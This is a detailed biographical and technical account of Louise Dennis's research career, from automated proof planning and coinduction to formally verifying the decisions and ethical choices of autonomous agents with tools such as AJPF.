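# Louise Dennis: a career from automated reasoning to verifiable autonomy

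## What did Louise Dennis study and build before she worked on autonomous systems?

Louise Dennis is a British computer scientist at the University of Manchester who uses mathematical proof to check the decisions of autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose their own actions without direct human control. Before that, she worked for more than a decade in automated reasoning, where researchers try to get computers to make logical inferences and, above all, prove theorems.

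The dates and titles below come from Dennis's *CV*.

| Years | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–1992 | BA, Mathematics and Philosophy | Oxford |
| 1993 | Research assistant/trainee in biocomputing (six months) | European Molecular Biology Laboratory, Heidelberg |
| 1993–1994 | MSc, Knowledge Based Systems | Edinburgh |
| 1994–1998 | PhD, Artificial Intelligence | Edinburgh |
| 1997–1998 | Teaching Assistant | Nottingham |
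| 1998–1999 | Research Associate, PROSPER | Glasgow |
| 2000–2001 | Research Fellow, Computational Modelling of Mathematical Reasoning | Edinburgh |
| 2001–2006 | Lecturer (teaching certificate completed 2005) | Nottingham |
| 2006–2009 | Research Associate, Model Checking Agent Programming Languages | Liverpool |
| 2009–2012 | Research Associate, Engineering Autonomous Space Software | Liverpool |
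| 2012–2014 | Research Associate, Reconfigurable Autonomy | Liverpool |
| 2014–2019 | Research Associate, Verifiable Autonomy | Liverpool |
| 2016–2019 | Knowledge Exchange Support Officer | Liverpool |
| 2019–2020 | Lecturer | Liverpool |
| From 2020 | Senior Lecturer | Manchester |

### Proof, testing and model checking

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, has a stated property. For example, a proof can show that two spreadsheet formulas agree on every input, whereas testing them on a thousand inputs shows only that they agree on those thousand.

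Dennis has worked on both of the main ways to get such a result, theorem proving and model checking. In theorem proving, a person or program derives the property from definitions and axioms by rules of logic, and a computer checks the steps, finds them, or both. In model checking, a program explores every state a system can reach to see whether the property always holds. Model checking needs little help from the user, but a system can easily have too many states for the computer to explore. A proof can cover infinitely many cases, but a person or program has to find it. Dennis's early research was on finding proofs automatically.

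### From logic to programs

In Pauli's *AI3SD Interview with Dr Louise Dennis* (2021), Dennis traces her path back to mathematical logic, where the two halves of her Oxford degree overlapped. Logic led her to symbolic artificial intelligence, which represents knowledge as explicit statements and uses rules to reason over them. She took an MSc in knowledge-based systems at Edinburgh, with a dissertation on semantic resolution, an automatic inference technique. She stayed for a PhD in the Department of Artificial Intelligence under Alan Bundy and Ian Green.

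Dennis's doctorate was about getting computers to prove mathematical theorems. She tells Pauli that the major application of that work is software verification, which is how she came to work on programs. A program in a well-defined language is a mathematical object, so a claim about what it computes is a theorem. Most of the theorems in her thesis stated that two programs produce the same result.

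### Planning a proof before carrying it out

A computer that searches for a proof by trying every rule of inference at every step soon has too many possibilities to explore. Bundy first proposed proof planning in 1988 to address this problem. Proofs in the same family tend to follow the same pattern. For example, a proof by induction splits into a base case and a step case. The prover then rewrites the step case until the induction hypothesis applies. A proof planner uses this knowledge to lay out the high-level steps first.

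A plan is made up of *methods*. Each method describes a stretch of proof by the kind of goal it fits, the conditions under which it applies and the new goals it leaves to be proved. Each method has a *tactic*, a small program that constructs the corresponding low-level inferences. The planner strings methods together, and a separate theorem prover then runs the tactics and checks every inference. The planner can therefore use rules of thumb, because the theorem prover will reject a bad plan.

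Proof critics are used when rules of thumb fail even though a proof exists, as sometimes happens. The planner's strategy determines which method should come next. If that method does not apply, a critic checks which of its conditions failed and revises the plan accordingly, perhaps going back to a much earlier choice.

### Coinduction and the relation nobody supplies

Dennis's thesis, *Proof Planning Coinduction* (1998), applied this machinery to infinite data, which are common in "lazy" programming languages such as Haskell. These languages compute a value only when it is needed, so a program can define the list of all natural numbers and still run, as long as it never needs the whole list.

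Ordinary induction proves a claim about lists by proving it for the empty list, then showing that it still holds each time an element is added. This doesn't cover infinite lists, which can't be built from the empty list in a finite number of steps. Coinduction works from the two observations one can make of a list: its head (the first element) and its tail (everything after that). Two lists *a* and *b* count as equal if no sequence of these observations can distinguish them. Computer scientists call such lists bisimilar and write *a* ∼ *b*.

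To prove *a* ∼ *b* by coinduction, one produces a relation R, a set of pairs, and shows two things:

1. The pair ⟨*a*, *b*⟩ belongs to R.
2. For every pair in R, any observation possible on one member is possible on the other, and the two results either form another pair in R or are already known to be bisimilar.

A relation that meets the second condition is a *bisimulation*. For lists, if the two lists in every pair in R have the same head, and their tails also form a pair in R, then one can keep taking tails forever without finding a difference.

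Coinduction is the exact dual of induction. For a monotone function F on sets, meaning that A ⊆ B implies F(A) ⊆ F(B), induction concerns the least fixed point, which is the intersection of all sets A with F(A) ⊆ A. Coinduction concerns the greatest fixed point, which is the union of all sets A with A ⊆ F(A). To show that something belongs to the greatest fixed point, it is enough to find one such A that contains it. In proofs of program equivalence, that A is the bisimulation.

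The rule does not provide a way to find R. Dennis's conference paper with Bundy and Green, *Using a generalisation critic to find bisimulations for coinductive proofs* (1997), points out that existing tools for functional languages left that to the user. One such tool, which Graham Collins had built inside the theorem prover HOL, could try the simplest possible relation, but if that failed the user had to work out a better one by hand. Dennis's program, CoCLAM, an extension of the Edinburgh planner CLAM, starts with the same relation and then tries to repair it.

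### A worked example

The fullest account of the method is the journal version by Dennis, Bundy and Green (1999), *Making a Productive Use of Failure to Generate Witnesses for Coinduction*. Their main example has two definitions of the stream *x*, *f*(*x*), *f*(*f*(*x*)), and so on:

```
h(f, x)    = x :: map(f, h(f, x))
iter(f, x) = x :: iter(f, f(x))
```

The symbol `::` puts an element on the front of a list, and `map(f, l)` applies *f* to every element of the list *l*. If *f* doubles a number and *x* is 1, both definitions give 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The first gets the tail of the stream by doubling every element of the whole stream, while the second gets it by starting a new stream from double the starting value.

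CoCLAM first tries the smallest relation that could work, which contains only pairs of the form ⟨`h(f, x)`, `iter(f, x)`⟩. The heads are both *x*, so they match. The tails are `map(f, h(f, x))` and `iter(f, f(x))`, and the attempt fails because that pair does not have the required form.

The obvious repair is to add the new pair to R and start again. For some theorems that is enough. Take a list that alternates *a*, *b*, *a*, *b* for ever, and compare it with the result of merging an endless list of *a*s with an endless list of *b*s. After one step the proof meets a new pair, after two steps it is back at the original one, and a relation with two kinds of pair closes the loop. Here, however, every repair creates the need for another:

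```
h(f, x)                     iter(f, x)
map(f, h(f, x))             iter(f, f(x))
map(f, map(f, h(f, x)))     iter(f, f(f(x)))
```

To a human reader the pattern is plain. CoCLAM detects it by *difference matching*, a procedure that compares two expressions and marks what one has in addition to the other. From the first row to the second, the left side has gained a `map(f, ...)` and the right side an `f(...)`. The critic takes this as a sign that structure is accumulating and replaces the sequence with a general description. Writing a raised N for "apply N times", the new relation contains, for every whole number N, the pair

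```
map(f)ᴺ(h(f, x))            iter(f, fᴺ(x))
```

When N = 0, this is the original pair, so the first condition holds. For the second, evaluating both sides one step gives fᴺ(x) as the head of each. The left tail is `map(f)` applied N times to `map(f, h(f, x))`, or N + 1 times to `h(f, x)`. The right tail is `iter` started from f(fᴺ(x)), which is fᴺ⁺¹(x). The tails therefore form the pair for N + 1, which is already in R, so the second condition holds and the proof is complete.

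The planner guides that last piece of rewriting with *rippling*, a technique CLAM already used for induction. It marks the parts of the goal that differ from the hypothesis and permits only rewrites that move these differences to where they don't stop the hypothesis from applying. In this example they become part of the value substituted for N, which is allowed because the hypothesis holds for every N.

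### How well it did

Dennis and colleagues tested CoCLAM on 53 theorems they had used while developing it and 54 they had left untouched until they considered it finished. CoCLAM found plans for 47 of the first group and 41 of the second. They attributed five of the 13 test failures to implementation faults, and after minor fixes the test score rose to 45. The original test score, 76 percent, is the stricter measure because the team made the fixes after seeing the results. But they did not change the proof strategy between the two runs.

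CoCLAM still failed on nine theorems, including some that look elementary. It ran out of time on the commutative, associative and distributive laws of multiplication. It usually timed out because it failed to match a new pair to a pattern it had already generalised, so it kept revising the relation indefinitely.

A more basic weakness was that CoCLAM could not evaluate expressions such as `map(f)ᴺ(...)` without extra rewrite rules, which the authors had to write by hand for most proofs that involved a generalisation. Some of these rules were not true in general, and the authors used them only where a list's length mattered and its contents did not. The planner found the bisimulation unaided, which was the hard part, but much of the surrounding proof still depended on a person anticipating what it would need.

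No critic can be right every time, because bisimilarity to a given program is undecidable. This one sometimes generalises when it should not, and it cannot produce a new function when repeated application is the wrong pattern. The authors had heard from people trying coinduction on hardware that such cases might be more common than they had thought. They acknowledged that their examples were mostly "toy" problems, because the literature offered few others.

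CoCLAM produced a proof plan, but the team had not yet connected CoCLAM to a theorem prover that could run the plan's tactics and certify the result. They named Collins's HOL tools as a likely candidate.

### PROSPER: proof inside other people's software

By then Dennis was working with Collins at Glasgow on PROSPER (Proof and Specification Assisted Design Environments). According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the project began because proof tools needed experts in logic and did not fit the way engineers designed hardware and software. The industrial partners were IFAD in Denmark, which sold a software design tool, and Prover Technology in Sweden.

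*The PROSPER Toolkit*, by Dennis, Collins and colleagues, describes the team's toolkit, which is built around a *proof engine*, a customised theorem prover that another program can operate. The engine used HOL98, a descendant of HOL. It connects to an application, such as a circuit design tool, and to existing verification tools as plug-ins, including the model checker SMV and Prover Technology's prover for propositional logic. A shared format for logical formulas, with versions in C, ML, Java and Python, lets the components exchange problems and answers. The engine can break a conjecture into parts, settle some itself and send the rest to suitable plug-ins.

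As a demonstration, the team added a function to Microsoft Excel called ISEQUAL, which takes two cells containing formulas and tries to determine whether the formulas agree for all possible values of the cells they refer to. The user types it like any other spreadsheet function and sees true, false or "unable to decide". It took fewer than 150 lines of code, but it handled only whole numbers, true/false values and a few simple operations, and it needed two computers running different operating systems, so Dennis and colleagues called it "clearly not marketable". The demonstration supports the claim that a prover can be attached quickly to a program that wasn't designed for one, but it doesn't show how much such a prover would catch in serious use.

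The toolkit's aims were modest by the standards of the field. The authors thought that the older programme of verifying whole systems against complete specifications had brought little benefit to large-scale design. They preferred to treat formal analysis as "an advanced or more effective form of testing" that removes more bugs, earlier. They also accepted less rigour. PROSPER used off-the-shelf tools, whereas a rival project, OMRS, called for tools to be rebuilt to a strict common architecture. The authors conceded that PROSPER's approach made it easier to assemble an unsound combination, and they planned to handle soundness problems case by case.

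According to CORDIS's *Helping proof tools PROSPER*, the project later delivered a workbench for verifying hardware and an interface that translated English phrases into temporal logic, a notation for how a system must behave over time. The toolkit paper won a prize at TACAS 2000, a conference on tools for building and analysing systems. Dennis's CV lists it as a best paper prize, but the conference's own page, *Sixth International Conference on Tools and Algorithms for the Construction and Analysis of Systems* (2000), identifies it as the award for the best technology transfer paper, worth 250 euros in books. The general best paper award went to work on a different subject.

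### Lambda-clam, and what a failed proof can tell a programmer

Dennis returned to Edinburgh in 2000 as a research fellow on one of Bundy's grants, and became a lecturer at Nottingham the following year. Proof planning remained her main subject. Her CV lists lambda-clam, a proof planner in the CLAM line, among the systems her research helped to develop. Lambda-clam works in higher-order logic, where variables can stand for functions as well as for objects such as numbers.

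Dennis's *Publications* lists papers on her work with it and on related topics. In 2001 she and Alan Smaill published a case study of rippling on ordinal arithmetic, which extends counting past the finite numbers. The next year she and Bundy compared the power and robustness of two proof critics, and in 2005 she, Mateja Jamnik and Martin Pollet compared lambda-clam with two other planners, Omega and IsaPlanner. She also co-wrote two papers outside logic, in 2003 and 2004, that used evolutionary robotics to study walking on two legs.

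The more original line of Dennis's work at Nottingham grew out of an almost accidental discovery with CoCLAM. Its authors had included two false statements in their test set, believing them true. When CoCLAM found no plan for either, they read the trace of its attempts and saw that the two sides of each statement permitted different observations. A failed proof can therefore mean either that the planner needs improving or that the theorem is false. When the theorem is that a program is correct, a false theorem means the program has a bug, and the point where the proof failed may help to find it.

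Dennis won a grant from Nottingham's fund for new lecturers to classify programming errors by how they make correctness proofs fail. A 2004 workshop paper used proof critics to diagnose errors in the base cases of recursive programs. In *What can be Learned from Failed Proofs of Non-Theorems?* (2005), Dennis and Nogueira asked whether a programmer can learn anything from a failed proof beyond what a counter-example would show. They answered that the branch where the proof fails can be mapped back to the code responsible.

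For example, suppose a function should remove every copy of an item from a list. It has three cases: the list is empty, the first element is the item, or the first element is something else. In the second case, the programmer mistakenly drops the first element and returns the rest of the list without checking it for more copies. Removing 1 from the list 1, 1 then leaves a 1 behind, which shows that the program is wrong but not which line is at fault. A proof by induction that the item never appears in the result splits into the same three cases as the program. The proof succeeds in the first and third cases. It fails in the second, which corresponds to the faulty line, because nothing guarantees that the unchecked rest of the list contains no copy of the item.

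In the 2006 paper *Proof-Directed Debugging and Repair*, Dennis, Monroy and Nogueira set out to clarify how this matching between the branches of a proof and the branches of a program works, with the goal of building tools for programmers. The same year, in *Enhancing Theorem Prover Interfaces with Program Slice Information*, Dennis proposed that the prover's interface record which of the program's rules took part in successful branches and which in unsuccessful ones, score how suspect each rule was, and highlight the code accordingly. The score is heuristic, because a correct rule can appear in a failed branch, and Dennis tried the scheme only on a small case study.

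All of this work dealt with programs that take an input and compute an answer. In 2006 Dennis left the lectureship for a research post at Liverpool, where she worked on model checking for agent programming languages.

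## How does her Liverpool work check the decisions of an autonomous system?

Dennis's new subject was programs that run continuously, take in information about their surroundings and choose what to do next. She worked on them with Michael Fisher, Rafael Bordini and others, first in the project on agent programming languages and then in Engineering Autonomous Space Software and Reconfigurable Autonomy. The Liverpool group worked on the space project with Sandor Veres, a control engineer then at the University of Southampton.

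### Separating decisions from control

In *Verifying autonomous systems* (2013), Fisher, Dennis and Webster give the example of an unmanned aircraft. One program picks a destination and an autopilot can then fly the aircraft there. The first program steps in again only if a fault or something unexpected calls for a new decision. The autopilot works with continuously changing quantities such as speed and position, and engineers already have mathematical techniques for analysing it. The decision-making program works with a limited set of yes-or-no facts, such as whether fuel pressure has dropped below a threshold, so a model checker has some chance of exploring all its states.

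The older approach describes both parts in a single hybrid automaton, a model in which the system jumps between states, each with its own equations of motion. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues argue in *Practical verification of decision-making in agent-based autonomous systems* (2014) that such models scale badly as decisions become more complicated, partly because tools must often treat the whole system as a unit. The tools also check a model of the system, whereas a regulator wants to know about the program that will actually run.

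In Dennis's work the decision-maker is a BDI agent, a program that chooses actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are stored statements about itself and its surroundings, which may be false. Its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the plans it has adopted to reach them. These terms don't imply that the program has a mind. The program stores the reasons for its choices as data, so a checker can inspect them. A neural network can also act autonomously, but the reasons for its choices are much harder to inspect.

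Dennis designed a BDI language, Gwendolen, so that agents written in it could be verified. A Gwendolen programmer mostly writes plans, and each plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. In an example from Fisher, Dennis and Webster, the trigger is the goal of eating. The guard requires the agent to believe it has money and not to believe it has food. In the body, the agent adopts the goal of getting to the shop, buys food, adopts the goal of getting home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten.

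### Exploring every run

The Gwendolen interpreter is a Java program that Dennis's group built with the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), their toolkit for making interpreters for BDI languages, so an existing model checker for Java, Java PathFinder, can run the agent. Java PathFinder is a special version of the software that executes Java programs, which notes every point where execution could go more than one way and goes back to try the alternatives. The Liverpool group extended it into Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which can also look up the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions during the run.

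Dennis, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, a later keynote paper with the same title as the 2013 article, shows how a check works on a robot with two plans. If it believes there is an obstacle, it stops. If it believes there is a path, it follows the path. The property to check is that whenever the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop. In temporal logic one can write this as

□(**B** obstacle → ◇**A** stop)

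where □ means "at every moment from now on", ◇ means "at some moment from now on", **B** means "the agent believes" and **A** means "the agent takes the action". Two yes-or-no facts make four cases. Suppose the programmer has mistakenly given the path plan priority over the obstacle plan:

| Obstacle? | Path? | What the agent does | Does the property hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing | Yes |
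| No | Yes | Follows the path | Yes |
| Yes | No | Stops | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Follows the path | No |

AJPF returns the fourth run as a counterexample. If the programmer swaps the priorities, all four runs pass. Dennis reports that the mistakes the method finds are typically of this kind, where nobody properly specified what to do when several things happen at once.

In a realistic case the facts also change while the agent is running. The researchers identify the possible inputs from the code that turns sensor data into beliefs. They then write a small Java environment that supplies a random selection of those inputs each time the agent acts, and AJPF follows every possible outcome of each random choice. The environment does not require braking to slow a car, or an obstacle to remain from one moment to the next. A property that passes therefore holds for any sequence of the modelled inputs,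 including unrealistic ones. However, *n* independent yes-or-no inputs have 2ⁿ combinations, and AJPF has to consider all of them after every action.

### Beliefs are not facts

A conventional safety proof shows □¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and her co-authors replace this with □**B**¬bad, which means that at every moment the agent believes nothing bad is happening. A robot with a broken camera could satisfy the second formula while driving into a wall, because it could still believe the way was clear.

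Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this, and defend the weaker claim on two grounds. The practical one is that nobody has an exact model of the world, so a proof about real outcomes always rests on assumptions, which tend to be hidden from users inside the model. The other is that we regard a person's behaviour as safe if they competently choose the safest option given the information they have. The three also think it matters, not least to the public, whether a robot caused danger by accident or knowingly.

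Aviation shows why a regulator might care about such a proof. Safety arguments for aircraft usually assume that a pilot with the right information will act safely, and go no further. With a software agent it is possible to check. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe an agent for an unmanned aircraft that was checked in AJPF against three of the British Rules of the Air. The rules say to turn right when another aircraft approaches head-on, to make turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and not to taxi without permission. The last of these became

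□(**B** taxiing → **B** taxiClearanceGiven)

Three rules are a very small part of what a pilot has to know, and the formula still concerns only what the agent believes about its clearance. But writing rules in this form can also reveal inconsistencies between them.

Proving facts about the world from a system's beliefs requires explicit assumptions. Dennis and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot searching a grid of squares for someone trapped after an earthquake. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. The researchers then assumed that the robot's sensors detect a person exactly when the two are in the same square, that its beliefs about its own position are correct, and that the person stays still. An ordinary logic prover used these assumptions to derive that the robot will actually find the person. If the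 person can move, the proof fails, because the two might never be in the same square at the same time.

The same example gives an early sign of how much computation the method needs. Checking that the robot leaves only if it believes it has found someone, or believes the area is empty, took 52 states and 31 seconds on a three-by-three grid, and 187 states and just over 14 minutes on a six-by-six grid. The number of states grew roughly in line with the number of squares, but the time grew far faster, which Dennis and colleagues attributed to the inefficient way Gwendolen made logical deductions.

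### Satellites in formation

The rescue robot was an example made up to explain the method. The satellite software was a better test because its developers had not originally written it with verification in mind. Satellites in low Earth orbit are in contact with any one ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, which is a good reason to let them handle some problems themselves.

Dennis and colleagues studied a case in which each satellite had to take its place in a formation and cope with a burst fuel line. It had thrusters on three axes, *x*, *y* and *z*, each with two fuel lines, so the agent could switch lines if pressure dropped. Conventional controllers steered the satellite, and an "abstraction engine" between them and the agent turned a stream of readings into statements such as "thruster *x* is broken". Before they started model checking, the team tested the software in simulation,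 with a "gremlin" program that inserted hardware failures, and on physical mock-ups, which they could push off course by hand.

| What AJPF proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| With no thruster failures, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 12 s |
| With any thruster able to fail, it eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
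| With only thruster *x* able to fail, and always repairable, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,754 | 9 min 4 s |
| A lead agent directing four satellites eventually believes they have formed a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |

Each result depends on stated assumptions. The first three, for instance, assume that the agent gets a route when it asks for one, and that following the route eventually leads it to believe it has arrived. The result for the lead agent assumes that every satellite eventually replies.

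Model checking found faults that simulation and physical testing had missed. The agent had no proper response if news of another broken thruster arrived after it had abandoned a manoeuvre, or if a thruster it had just repaired was reported broken again. The programmers added plans for these cases. Fisher, Dennis and Webster mention another bug, in which a satellite that was ordered to move elsewhere while recovering from a fault could end up trying to go to two places at once. These discoveries are probably the best evidence for the method, since a tester would have had to think of each coincidence in advance.

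The table also shows how quickly the work of checking grows. The first check involved two possible inputs and the second involved eight. The repair property covers only thruster *x* because adding the conditions for the other two made the problem too large to set up in reasonable time. For the same reason, the team left out thruster failures when they checked several satellites together. They also didn't consider corrupted messages or malicious agents. In the preprint of the same article, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) call AJPF's slowness their most urgent problem.

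### Cars that have to keep to time

One way round the problem is to leave part of the proof to a different tool. The preprint gives an example with adaptive cruise control. Another group, Loos and colleagues, had used a theorem prover to show that cars will not collide if they accelerate only when they are a safe distance from the car in front, and had worked out a formula for that distance. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent with extra aims, such as driving at the speed limit and following the British rules on overtaking. They then used AJPF to show that this more complicated agent still accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. They did not repeat the collision proof, which relied on this condition.

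Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, extend the idea to platoons, in which a professional drives the lead vehicle and the others follow it automatically, about five metres apart. A vehicle that wants to join in the middle asks the leader for permission. The leader has the platoon open a gap of about 17 metres, then sends its agreement. The joining vehicle's driver changes lane manually. Automatic speed control then takes over, followed by automatic steering once the vehicle is within 20 metres of the one ahead.

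A Gwendolen agent in each vehicle managed this procedure. For example, the goal of joining triggers the plan for changing lane. The plan's guard requires the agent to believe that the leader has agreed, and not to believe that the vehicle has already changed lane. Its body keeps speed and steering under manual control, starts the lane change and waits until the agent believes the change is complete. With AJPF, the researchers proved that a vehicle never starts to change lane if it never believes it has the leader's agreement. The agent verification took around 12 hours.

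AJPF was too slow to check a whole platoon and couldn't handle timing. For these checks, Kamali and colleagues used Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. They modelled a leader and three followers, reducing each agent to its incoming and outgoing messages and commands. Engineers supplied the timings, such as 15 to 25 seconds for a lane change. Uppaal showed that a vehicle receives the leader's agreement only after the gap has opened, and that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds. Verifying these properties took less than three seconds, but this isn't a fair comparison with AJPF because the Uppaal model left out the agents' internal reasoning.

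Kamali and colleagues also proved a theorem for combining the two sets of results. For AJPF, they replaced statements such as "a message arrives within three seconds" with "a message eventually arrives". The looser version allows everything the stricter one does and more, so anything AJPF proves about the agent under the looser version remains true under the stricter one. For Uppaal, they relied on the agent's computation time being negligible. The theorem also applies only if every requirement keeps time and belief separate, so it doesn't cover "the agent will believe within five seconds that it has finished".

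Together, the results imply that a vehicle won't start joining until there is room for it. This depends on the vehicle being right when it believes it has permission, so a forged message would defeat this guarantee. Another weakness is that the researchers built the Uppaal model by hand, although they checked its untimed behaviour against the agent code. They also had to leave out procedures that a real platoon would need for coping with delayed communications, including the one for dissolving the platoon, because AJPF could not verify any property with them included.

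### Noticing when an assumption fails

Another way to reduce the number of states is to rule out inputs that shouldn't occur. In the cruise-control example, one might assume that a driver never presses the brake and the accelerator together. But if a driver does, the proof no longer applies, possibly without anyone realising.

To deal with this, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, write each assumption as a "trace expression", a formal description of which sequences of events are allowed. One program turns the expression into the environment that AJPF uses for its proof. Another turns it into a runtime monitor, which reports any event that the expression doesn't allow while the system runs.

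They tried this on a cruise-control agent with four inputs: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. They set out to prove, roughly, that the car always eventually either believes it is safe or brakes. With every combination of inputs allowed, the proof took 949 states and almost 19 minutes. When they assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once, and accelerates only when it is safe, it took 355 states and under five minutes.

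Ferrando and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption is wrong by changing the agent so that it could no longer overrule the driver. The property was now false in general, since a driver who keeps accelerating can stop the car from ever braking. It was still true under the assumption, so AJPF verified it. In a motorway simulator, the researchers could make the car crash by accelerating when it was unsafe to do so, and the monitor reported that the driver had broken the assumption.

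The monitor raises the alarm at the moment of the unsafe acceleration, which may be too late to prevent a crash. Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a human or a failsafe system, but they didn't implement either option. The monitor is more obviously useful during testing, when developers can still correct an assumption and run the proof again.

### Putting the parts together

In the keynote paper, Dennis argues that each component of an autonomous system, not just the agent, needs to be verified with a tool suited to it. She describes a rescue rover in which every module has a contract stating that if its inputs meet certain conditions, its output will meet certain others. One agent's contract guarantees that if the rover needs to recharge, the agent will make the charger the destination. The route planner's contract guarantees that every route it suggests includes the destination.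 Her group checked the agent in AJPF and the planner in Event-B, another formal method. They then used the contracts to prove that if every available route is too long for the remaining battery power, the rover will eventually plan a trip to the charger, provided a route to it exists.

The contracts show which evidence is meant to support each claim, but that evidence can fail to establish the whole claim. Dennis notes that the AJPF proofs covered particular positions on the map, whereas the agent's contract covers any position.

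Dennis and Fisher brought the approach together in *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, a textbook for professionals, researchers and graduate students that Cambridge University Press published in 2023. The book covers the architecture of autonomous systems first, then agents, Gwendolen and formal verification. Dennis had already applied the same tools to ethical choices in the Verifiable Autonomy project, which began in 2014.

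### Lego Rovers

Dennis became a STEM Ambassador, a volunteer who promotes science and technology to young people, in 2010. In 2013, while at Liverpool, she started Lego Rovers, a workshop that uses robots to introduce autonomous systems and their programming to children aged about 7 to 14. According to Dennis, she has run it at schools across the North West of England, at the World Museum in Liverpool and at the Cheltenham Science Festival. It was also a challenge problem in a NASA hackathon, and the Science and Technology Facilities Council, a British research funder, gave it a small grant under the name Lego Rovers Evolution.

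## How did she extend verification to ethical choices?

Regulators expect a pilot to follow the Rules of the Air, but they assume the pilot will break them if a life depends on it. Dennis's colleagues had checked a software agent against those rules, but their checks did not show when the agent would break them or what it would do instead.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues took up this problem in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013). One of them, Marija Slavkovik, was a computer scientist then at Liverpool and later at the University of Bergen, and she became Dennis's regular co-author on machine ethics. In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (2018), the two described machine ethics as enabling autonomous systems to uphold the ethical, legal and social norms of their surroundings.

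### Choosing the least bad plan

Other researchers had proposed an "ethical governor" for military unmanned aircraft, which blocks any plan it classes as unethical, but this is little help when every option is bad. Dennis and colleagues designed an agent that may breach an ethical concern only if no better option is available.

In normal flight the agent does no ethical reasoning, because the researchers assume that the plans its programmers wrote are ethical and comply with the Rules of the Air. If it has no plan for its goal, or its plans aren't working, it gets new ones from a separate planner. The planner lists the ethical concerns that each new plan might breach, and the agent compares the lists.

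The researchers started from four general concerns, listed here from most to least serious: harming people, harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging other property. Someone has to make these concrete for each phase of flight, since moving ten metres to the left might endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. Each concrete concern has a rank, which is higher for more serious breaches.

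In one case, which the team developed from discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot, the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe landing site. The planner offers three options:

| Where to land | Concerns the plan might breach, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), rule against flying below 500 feet (2), own aircraft (1) |
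| Field with people in it | People (5), rule against flying below 500 feet (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), rule against flying below 500 feet (2) |

One plan is more ethical than another if it breaches fewer concerns at the highest rank where the two differ. Landing in the field with people is less ethical than either alternative because it breaches more concerns at rank 5. Landing in the field with power lines and landing on the road breach the same number of concerns at rank 4, but only the power-line field has a breach at rank 3, so the agent lands on the road.

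Under this rule, a single more serious breach outweighs any number of lesser ones. The agent treats a concern as either breached or not, however severe or likely the damage would be. That keeps the comparison simple enough to check, but it also means that a remote chance of hitting someone counts the same as a near certainty.

The team built the method into Ethan, an extension of Gwendolen, so that AJPF could verify it. They tested it on a case where an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the rules require, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The planner then suggests turning left, returning to base or making an emergency landing. AJPF explored every order in which these plans might succeed or fail, allowing the other aircraft to appear or disappear at any point. It proved four properties, which together show that if the chosen plan breaches some concern, every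 plan the agent has not yet tried breaches one at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

These properties don't fully establish that the agent always picks the least bad plan. Once turning left has failed, both remaining plans risk hitting an aircraft, which is ranked 4. The emergency landing is worse because it also risks hitting objects on the ground and breaks the 500-foot rule. Yet all four properties would still hold if the agent chose it. Dennis and her co-authors noted that more properties of the same kind can cover the full claim. They called the work preliminary and left open how well it would scale.

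The same four researchers gave a fuller account in a 2016 journal article, *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*. Dennis and Fisher restate its definitions in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024). A principle, written Eφ, means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow φ to be false. For example, φ might be "no person comes to harm". An ethical policy is a finite set of such principles, ranked by how bad it is to violate each one, with ties allowed.

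In the article's version of the landing case, an empty field may also be available, and landing there would violate none of the principles. AJPF checked every combination of available landing sites and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft lands on a public road only if there is no empty field. This was partly a check on the ranking of the principles, since a bad order could have sent the aircraft to a site nobody wanted.

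### A robot, two people and a hole

Between those two publications, ethics became part of a larger project, Verifiable Autonomy, which Dennis worked on from 2014 to 2019. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded the project, which brought together computer scientists at Liverpool, roboticists at the University of the West of England and control engineers at Sheffield. One of its aims was to find out which ethical or legal requirements people would want to verify, and to extend the agent-checking methods to handle them.

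Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, who led the West of England team, had once doubted that building ethical robots was worthwhile. In *Ethical robots*, he describes slowly changing his mind and credits Fisher with "doggedly arguing" the case.

Winfield's group had built a robot with a "consequence engine". Before the robot acts, the engine simulates each available action and predicts what will happen to the robot and any people nearby. In their main scenario, a person is walking towards a hole. The robot normally avoids bumping into people, but it may bump into someone to stop them falling in. The group suggested scoring each outcome by severity, with 0 if the person or robot is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall.

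They tested the idea on e-pucks, which are small, simple robots, and used other e-pucks to stand in for people. When only one "person" was in danger, the robot saved it every time. With two in danger, it saved at least one in about 58 percent of runs and both in 9 percent.

Such trials show how often a rescue succeeds, but they can't rule out that the robot will sometimes choose badly. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, therefore used the AIL toolkit to rebuild the engine as a separate component that AJPF could check. Winfield's version had combined ethics and progress towards the goal in a single weighted score. The new engine first keeps only the actions with the lowest total severity for people, then narrows those to the ones with the lowest total severity for the robot. The robot then picks the remaining action that takes it closest to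 its goal.

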